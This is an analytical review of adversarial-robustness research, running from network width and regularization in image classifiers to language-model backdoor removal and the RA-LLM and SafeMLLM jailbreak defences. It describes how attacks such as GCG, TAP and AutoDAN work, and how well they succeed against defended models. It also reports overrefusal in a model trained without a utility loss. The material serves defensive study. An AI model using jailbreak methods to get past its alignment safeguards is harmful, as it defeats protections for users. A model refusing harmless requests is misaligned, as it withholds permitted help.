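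The drop in robust accuracy from width 5 to width 10 is also doubtful, because it is only 0.27 points and the reported spread for width 10 is ±0.39. Wu and colleagues ran three other attacks on these networks, and the wider one was more accurate under each, by 0.88 points under Carlini-Wagner, 0.55 under FAB and 0.85 under Square Attack. The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In the early version of the paper, which gives a single figure per network, width 10 is ahead even under PGD at λ = 6, by 57.19% to 55.88%. The best evidence for a real drop comes from ordinary adversarial training at λ = 1, where robust accuracy fell from 50.87% at width 5 to 50.12% at width 10.

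Wu and colleagues then tried six values of λ from 6 to 21 at each width. The best value was 9 for width 1 (48.01% robust accuracy), 12 for width 5 (55.61%) and 18 for width 10 (56.43%). Wider networks are therefore more robust if λ grows with width, but most of the 8.4-point gain comes from going from width 1 to width 5, and going from 5 to 10 adds less than one point.

At width 10, raising λ from 6 to 18 lowers natural accuracy by 2.7 points and raises stability by 4.8 points. Robust accuracy rises by 2.25 points under PGD, but the size of the gain also depends on the attack here. In the separate comparison of four attacks, the gain was about 2.1 points under PGD, 1.4 under FAB and only 0.6 under Carlini-Wagner.

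The pattern held in ordinary adversarial training, where the best λ rose from 1.25 at width 1 to 2 at width 10. Since 2 was the largest value tried, the best setting for the widest network may be higher. On DenseNet, a different architecture, a larger λ also worked better for the wider network, but the gain was only about a third of a point. Wu and colleagues also compared two widths on ImageNet, using a fast form of adversarial training and λ = 1 for both. Doubling the width lowered stability from 72.29% to 70.10% but raised robust accuracy from 38.34% to 51.65%.

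### What the theory establishes

Wu and colleagues explain the drop in stability through the local Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which the loss changes within the allowed region around an image. A change of size ε can raise the loss by at most εL, which caps the robust regularization term. They then look at how L depends on width.

Their lemma covers a fully connected network with H layers of width m, whose weights stay close to their random starting values. It bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to the input by a quantity of order √(mH). Quadrupling the width therefore doubles the bound. The proof splits the gradient into two parts. The gradient of the untrained network is at most of order √(mH). Training and the perturbation together change it by at most the order of

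(R/√m + ε)^(1/3) · H² · √(m log m)

where R sets how far the weights may move. The lemma assumes that R/√m + ε is at most c/(H⁶(log m)³) for a small constant c, which keeps this second part below the first.

Wu and colleagues write that the local Lipschitz constant scales as the square root of the width, but the lemma only shows that it grows no faster than that. An upper bound that grows with width does not prove that wider networks are less stable. Two networks with upper bounds of 100 and 200 may both have a gradient of 10.

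The lemma's assumptions are also far from the experiments. It assumes that training barely moves the weights, which theorists call "lazy" training and which leaves out much of what real networks learn. For a 34-layer network, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the lemma applies only to perturbations smaller than a billionth. λ does not appear in the bound, so the lemma can't be used to estimate how much a larger λ would help.

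The measurements provide separate, more direct evidence. During TRADES training on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues recorded the largest gradient norm among the ten steps of each training attack, for widths 1, 3, 5 and 10. Wider networks generally had larger norms. Ten points along one attack path can miss the steepest place in the box, so these figures underestimate the true constants. They also describe the loss, which can change sharply without changing the predicted label.

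### Width Adjusted Regularization

Searching for the best λ on a wide network is expensive, because every value requires a full round of adversarial training. Wu and colleagues noticed that the best λ does not carry over from narrow to wide networks, but that the best ratio of natural risk to robust regularization stays roughly the same. Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR) finds this target ratio, ζ, on a cheap narrow network. It then adjusts λ throughout the training of the wide one:

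λ_new = max( λ_old + 0.1 · (ζ − natural risk / robust regularization), 0 )

In their example, a network of half the basic width gave ζ = 30. If the wide network's current ratio were 25, its robust regularization would be too large relative to the natural risk, so λ would rise by 0.1 × (30 − 25) = 0.5. At a ratio of 32, λ would fall by 0.2.

| Method, width 10 | Final λ | Robust accuracy under PGD (%) | GPU hours |
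|---|---|---|---|
| λ carried over from the narrow network | 6 | 54.18 | 50 |
| Search over six values | 18 | 56.43 | 192 |
| WAR | 16.43 | 56.46 | 50 |

The 50 hours include 18 for tuning the narrow network, so WAR matched the full search in about a quarter of the time. At width 5, WAR gave λ = 14.37 and the full search gave 12, but robust accuracy was practically identical, so a rough value of λ seems to be good enough.

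Under AutoAttack, the paper reports 54.73% for WAR at width 10 and 53.08% for the original TRADES model. But the early version, which does not mention WAR, gives the same 54.73% for a network with λ fixed at 21, so the score probably came from a hand-picked λ, not from WAR. Wu and colleagues had also changed the learning-rate schedule, so λ may not explain the whole 1.65-point gain.

Trained using WAR and extra unlabelled images, a 28-layer network of width 10 scored 60.02%, half a point above the published baseline of the same size. Doubling its width raised the score to 61.84%, so in this comparison the added width contributed more than the new way of setting λ.

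### The case for more parameters

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2021. They proved a "law of robustness" for models whose training error is below the noise level in the labels. If such a model has p parameters and fits n examples with d input values each, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/p). Fitting the examples smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, compared with about n to fit them at all. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million, more than three times the 46 million parameters of a 34-layer WideResNet of width 10. This comparison is rough because it ignores constants and treats every pixel value as a separate dimension.

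The two results are compatible. Bubeck and Sellke give a lower bound, so a model with too few parameters can't be smooth. The lemma by Wu and colleagues gives an upper bound, under which a wide network may or may not be smooth. A large network may have smooth solutions that ordinary training misses, and a larger λ is one way to push training towards them. Wu and colleagues take a similar view of an earlier version of the law for two-layer networks, and conclude that wider networks need stronger regularization.

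At NeurIPS 2022, Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to reconcile the two lines of theory. For lazy training with a common way of setting the initial weights, they bound a network's sensitivity by an expression of order

√(L³m/o) · e^(−m/L³) + 1

where L is now the number of layers, m the width and o the number of outputs. As width grows, the bound first rises and then falls towards a constant. It peaks at m = L³/2, which is 500 for a ten-layer network. They observed the same rise and fall in fully connected networks on MNIST. For two-layer networks outside the lazy regime, they found that width helps early in training.

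Zhu and colleagues also use the term "perturbation stability", but they mean the average change in a network's output under random changes to the input, so a larger value means a less stable network. Adversarial changes are far more damaging than random ones, and Zhu and colleagues used ordinary training in their experiments. Their results therefore weaken the theoretical argument that width must reduce robustness, but do not test Wu and colleagues' claim about adversarial training.

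### Where the width goes

Wu and colleagues widened all three stages of a WideResNet equally in the networks they compared. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, a NeurIPS 2021 paper that Gu also co-wrote, Huang, Wang and colleagues changed the width of one stage at a time. They used ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tested with 20-step PGD. Narrowing either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy. Reducing the last stage's widening factor from 10 to 4 raised it from 52.04% to 54.28% and cut the number of parameters from 46 million to 17 million.

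Huang and colleagues then scaled this improved shape up and down.

| Parameters (millions) | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 80.61 | 50.90 |
| 4.27 | 84.31 | 54.07 |
| 17.05 | 87.00 | 54.99 |
| 38.33 | 87.68 | 55.33 |
| 68.12 | 88.12 | 55.35 |

Larger networks did better every time, but the last 30 million parameters added almost nothing. The 17-million-parameter network scores 54.99% here and 54.28% in the earlier comparison, so differences of less than a point should be interpreted cautiously. That includes the 0.82-point difference between widths 5 and 10 in the tuned comparison by Wu and colleagues.

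Their measurements also support part of the Lipschitz explanation. Narrowing the last stage lowered the whole network's Lipschitz constant and improved its perturbation stability. Narrowing the first stage made the early layers smoother but not the whole network. Total width is therefore a poor guide to stability, and changing the network's shape is an alternative to raising λ.

### Model size since then

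Theorists have since extended the law of robustness and found limits to it. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved the original two-layer conjecture for ReLU and similar networks, up to a logarithmic factor and with no limit on the size of the weights. If such a network has m neurons and fits n noisy labels, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/m). Shmalo also constructed a network with only 2n neurons that fits well-separated, high-dimensional data with a bounded Lipschitz constant. This shows that smooth solutions exist in that setting, but not that training finds them. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to classification, where models again need on the order of nd parameters to combine low training error with stable, confident predictions.

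However, the requirement of nd parameters depends on the data. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, a condition under which smooth functions stay nearly constant over most of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that data in general may not require so many parameters. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a lower bound from this line of work that grows as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, this is about 1.004, so ignoring constants, the bound rules out almost nothing.

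In the more recent experiments, larger models were more robust, but the tests were weaker. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), average attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. It was close to 50% for compact models such as ResNet-50 and below 15% for the largest version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta. The average covers random perturbations, masks laid over the image, and standard sets of corrupted or restyled images. Unlike PGD, none of these tests looks for the worst change to a particular image.

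Experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues support making adversarially trained networks wider, although the gains shrink quickly and depend on λ and on where the extra channels are added. The lemma by Wu and colleagues does not prove that width itself makes these networks less stable, so that claim still rests on measurements.

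## 2021 to 2026: from image classifiers to the safety of language models

After finishing the doctorate in 2021, Chen moved gradually from images to language. According to Chen's publication list, the hard-label setting of RayS was the first part of the earlier research to be applied to text. LeapAttack (KDD 2022) and PAT (KDD 2023), both led by Muchao Ye, are hard-label attacks on text. LeapAttack's title includes the phrase "gradient-based optimization", the approach that RayS had avoided. Chen also continued to work on optimisation, much of it for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

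A second line of work dealt with backdoors, hidden triggers that someone plants in a model. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input. At NeurIPS 2022, Shuwen Chai and Chen presented a way to erase backdoors by "adversarial weight masking". PromptFix (NAACL 2024), led by Tianrong Zhang, removes backdoors from language models without changing the models' weights. It adds two sets of soft tokens, learned vectors that the model processes like words. One set is trained to imitate the unknown trigger, and the other to cancel its effect. This resembles adversarial training, in which a simulated attacker and a defender are trained against each other.

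From 2024, many of the papers concern alignment, which means training a model to follow human preferences, including by refusing harmful requests. In two of the 2024 papers, teams led by Hangfan Zhang and Yuanpu Cao found that people with access to an open-weight model can undo its alignment, sometimes in ways that safety tests miss.

### RA-LLM: deleting words to expose a jailbreak

Bochuan Cao and Yuanpu Cao (equal first authors), Lu Lin and Chen proposed a defence called RA-LLM in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023), which appeared at ACL 2024. The defence relies on the fact that jailbreaks often fail when part of the input is missing. The model then refuses the harmful request, but it usually still answers a harmless request with part missing.

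The check works as follows:

1. The model answers the full request. If the answer opens with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry", the system rejects the request.
2. Otherwise, the system makes 20 copies of the request and deletes a random 30% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from each.
3. The model begins an answer to each copy and stops after ten tokens, which is usually enough to reveal a refusal.
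4. If more than 20% of the copies lead to a refusal, the system rejects the request. Otherwise, it returns the original answer.

The threshold is above zero because deletion can also spoil harmless questions. "Do you like apples?" may become "Do you apples?", and the model may reply that it can't answer. The method needs no retraining and no second model to judge harm.

### What the guarantee covers

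Suppose a malicious question has N tokens and the attacker inserts an unbroken block of M tokens somewhere in it. Let p be the share of tokens deleted and t the threshold for rejection. The proof compares this text with a padded version, in which M meaningless tokens replace the attacker's block. Whenever the deletion removes the whole block, what remains of the two texts is identical. The model's chances of refusing them can therefore differ by no more than the chance that part of the block survives, which is

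c = 1 − C(N, k) / C(N + M, k), with k = (1 − p)(N + M)

where k is the number of tokens kept and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the model refuses the padded question with probability above t + c, wherever the padding sits, it refuses the attacked one with probability above t. RA-LLM then rejects the request, given enough copies. The theorem also requires N ≥ M(1 − p)/p, because otherwise the deletion is too small to remove the whole block. With p = 0.3, the question must be at least 2.33 times as long as the inserted text.

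The condition on t + c is much harder to meet. The chance of deleting all M inserted tokens is at most p^M, which is 30% for one token and 9% for two. For one token, c is 0.7, so with t = 0.2 the model must refuse the padded question more than 90% of the time. For two tokens, t + c is at least 1.11, which no probability can reach. So at the experiments' settings, the theorem covers only single-token insertions. Deleting more tokens would extend the guarantee, but Cao and colleagues found that it also makes the system reject many more harmless requests.

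### How well RA-LLM worked

The evidence for RA-LLM is therefore experimental and comes from tests on models from 2023. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. GCG uses gradients to build a suffix of seemingly random text, either for one request or to work across many. TAP uses another language model to refine a prompt, and AutoDAN evolves a handwritten prompt.

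| Attack | Vicuna | Vicuna with RA-LLM | Guanaco | Guanaco with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, individual | 98.7 | 10.7 | 96.0 | 6.7 |
| GCG, transfer | 83.3 | 11.3 | 78.7 | 8.7 |
| Handwritten prompts | 98.7 | 12.0 | 94.7 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 98.0 | 16.0 | 98.0 | 12.7 |
| AutoDAN | 90.7 | 42.0 | 98.7 | 16.7 |

According to the abstract, RA-LLM cuts attack success rates to "around 10% or less", but an appendix shows that AutoDAN still succeeded 42% of the time on Vicuna. AutoDAN's prompts are more natural than GCG's suffixes, but that can't fully explain the result, because RA-LLM also stopped most of the handwritten prompts.

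RA-LLM covered a wider range of attacks than a simpler filter that rejects improbable-looking text. On Vicuna, the filter stopped every individual GCG attack but none of the handwritten prompts.

The effect on harmless requests was small. On 150 real search queries, the share answered fell from 99.3% to 98.7% for Vicuna and from 95.3% to 92.0% for Guanaco. But ordinary search queries rarely sound dangerous, so this test barely measures the effect on harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

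Cao and colleagues report that the check adds less than 20% to the running time, but they measured this on attacks. The system stops checking an attack after enough refusals, while a harmless request has to go through most of the 20 copies. Checking all 20 added 42% to 44% to the running time. At the GPT-4 prices they used, the extra tokens could cost 1.25 times as much as the original answer.

They also tried attacks adapted to the defence. They repeated the adversarial text so that more of it would survive deletion, but this lowered the success rate from 11% to between 3% and 6%. TAP and AutoDAN never succeeded when run directly against the defended model. GCG failed to converge when they deleted random tokens at each step of its search.

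Cao and colleagues suspect that TAP and AutoDAN failed because RA-LLM returns the same message for every rejected request, which gives the search no direction. But RayS succeeded against image classifiers using only the predicted label, so the failure of attacks that need richer feedback is weak evidence that no attack would work.

### SafeMLLM: adversarial training against jailbreaks

SafeMLLM, a defence for multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, is more closely linked to the early work. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* introduced it as a preprint in February 2025, and the figures below come from that version. Ziyi Yin led the work with Yuanpu Cao, Han Liu, Ting Wang, Chen and Fenglong Ma, and CVPR accepted the paper for 2026. They believed it was the first use of adversarial training against jailbreaks of multimodal models. Another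 group made a similar claim for *E²AT* (2025) a month after the preprint.

A language model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. SafeMLLM's simulated attacker changes these vectors directly. It places eight adjustable vectors before a harmful question, in place of an adversarial image, and eight after it, in place of an adversarial text suffix. The vectors don't have to match any real word or image.

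For each harmful question, GPT-4 Turbo writes the opening of a compliant answer, c, and a refusal, r. The inner step of training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the vectors 40 times to reduce

L_attack = −Σ [ log p(c) + w · log σ( log p(c) − log p(r) ) ]

Here p is the model's probability of a response, given the question with the added vectors, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and w is a weight set to 0.1. The first term raises the probability of compliance, and the second raises it relative to the probability of refusal. Yin and colleagues chose this comparison because only lowering the probability of a refusal could make the model produce nonsense.

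The outer step keeps the vectors fixed and updates the model to reduce the same expression with c and r swapped. It also adds a utility loss to keep the model answering ordinary questions about images. Each round uses four harmful questions and four ordinary ones, and training runs for 250 rounds. The image encoder stays frozen, and training changes only a small set of parameters added to the rest of the model. The process takes about four hours on one A100 GPU.

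Using so few vectors saves computation. In LLaVA-13B, one of the models tested, an image takes up 576 tokens. Optimising a real adversarial image for that model took 264 seconds per round, compared with 39 seconds for SafeMLLM. Both versions reduced the success of an image attack to zero.

### Results and cost to usefulness

Yin and colleagues tested the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. The table gives the average attack success rate across all six models. The ImgJP and VAA attacks optimise images, while FigStep and MM-SafetyBench hide harmful words inside images. R2D2 and CAT are earlier adversarial training methods, designed for text-only models, that Yin and colleagues applied to the language part of each model.

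| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 64.00 | 32.00 | 19.83 | 1.50 |
| VAA | 35.83 | 12.00 | 4.58 | 0.42 |
| GCG | 59.00 | 23.17 | 9.67 | 0.00 |
| AutoDAN | 81.17 | 41.33 | 26.00 | 0.17 |
| FigStep | 35.00 | 26.00 | 18.67 | 0.00 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 16.46 | 11.42 | 7.92 | 0.10 |

The first four attacks had full access to the defended model, which makes the low figures more impressive. Published defences have often failed against stronger or different attacks, as the earlier defences did in these tests. But all six attacks existed before SafeMLLM, and Yin and colleagues do not report one designed to defeat it. ImgJP and GCG also have much the same goal as the attack used in training, which is to make the model begin its reply by complying. Chen and Gu's work on falsely robust models had shown the danger of relying on attacks that share an objective.

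The larger models resisted ImgJP slightly better, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the greater number of trainable parameters. This relates to the question of network width, but the evidence is weak. The largest gap was six successful attacks out of 100 on LLaVA-7B and none on LLaVA-13B. The two versions of MiniGPT-4 differ in their language models as well as in size.

The models tested are also small. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a later benchmark, covers ten open-source and eight closed-source models and reports that they are vulnerable to multimodal jailbreaks.

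SafeMLLM seems to have done little harm to the models' overall usefulness. On MM-Vet, a test of 217 questions about images, the total score rose for five of the six models and fell only for InstructBLIP-7B, from 29.8 to 29.1. The score for reading text in images fell from 22.6 to 13.5 for InstructBLIP-7B and from 14.2 to 9.3 for MiniGPT-4-13B, although Yin and colleagues conclude that quality held up in all respects. Better scores in other areas, such as recognising objects, made up for much of these losses in the total.

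Models trained without the utility loss refused far too many requests. One refused to count the sinks in a bathroom, citing safety. GPT-4 Turbo's rating of InstructBLIP-13B's answers to ordinary questions fell from 7.34 to 1.97 out of 10. Refusing every request would protect a model from jailbreaks, just as giving every image the same label would make a classifier stable. SafeMLLM gives the defence and utility losses equal weight. Wu and colleagues had found that the best balance between accuracy and stability depends on the network, but Yin and colleagues do not report trying other weights between the two extremes.

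### The evidence for continuity

SafeMLLM shares its two-step structure with adversarial training for images. Yin and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues for the number of inner steps, but they cite none of Chen's three early papers. Adversarial training was already a standard method, so the shared structure doesn't show that those papers influenced SafeMLLM.

RA-LLM only resembles Chen's early work. Its test of whether a model still answers a prompt after random deletions is similar to perturbation stability. Cao and colleagues credit part of their proof to a 2023 paper by Jiehang Zeng and colleagues, which defended text classifiers by randomly masking words. They cite PAT, the hard-label text attack that Chen co-wrote, but none of the three early papers. Neither defence paper describes itself as a continuation of Chen's early work, so any influence has to be inferred from the methods and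 the publication record.

Some of the early methods have no direct equivalent for text. RayS can move an image a little further along a ray and check the label again, but words can't be changed in such small steps. SafeMLLM avoids this problem by working with embeddings, which can change continuously, so its simulated attacker can make changes that no typed prompt could produce.

The perturbation limit ε also loses much of its purpose, because a person attempting a jailbreak doesn't need the input to look normal. Yin and colleagues set no limit on the adversarial images in their ImgJP and VAA tests. SafeMLLM's training has no such limit either, and the paper uses ε for a learning rate.

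Success is harder to measure as well. An image classifier's answer can be checked against the correct label, but deciding whether text is harmful takes judgment. Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave a meaningful answer without a typical refusal. Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the answer contained detailed harmful content, and did not count a bare promise to help. The success rates in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for attacks that appear in both, such as GCG and AutoDAN.
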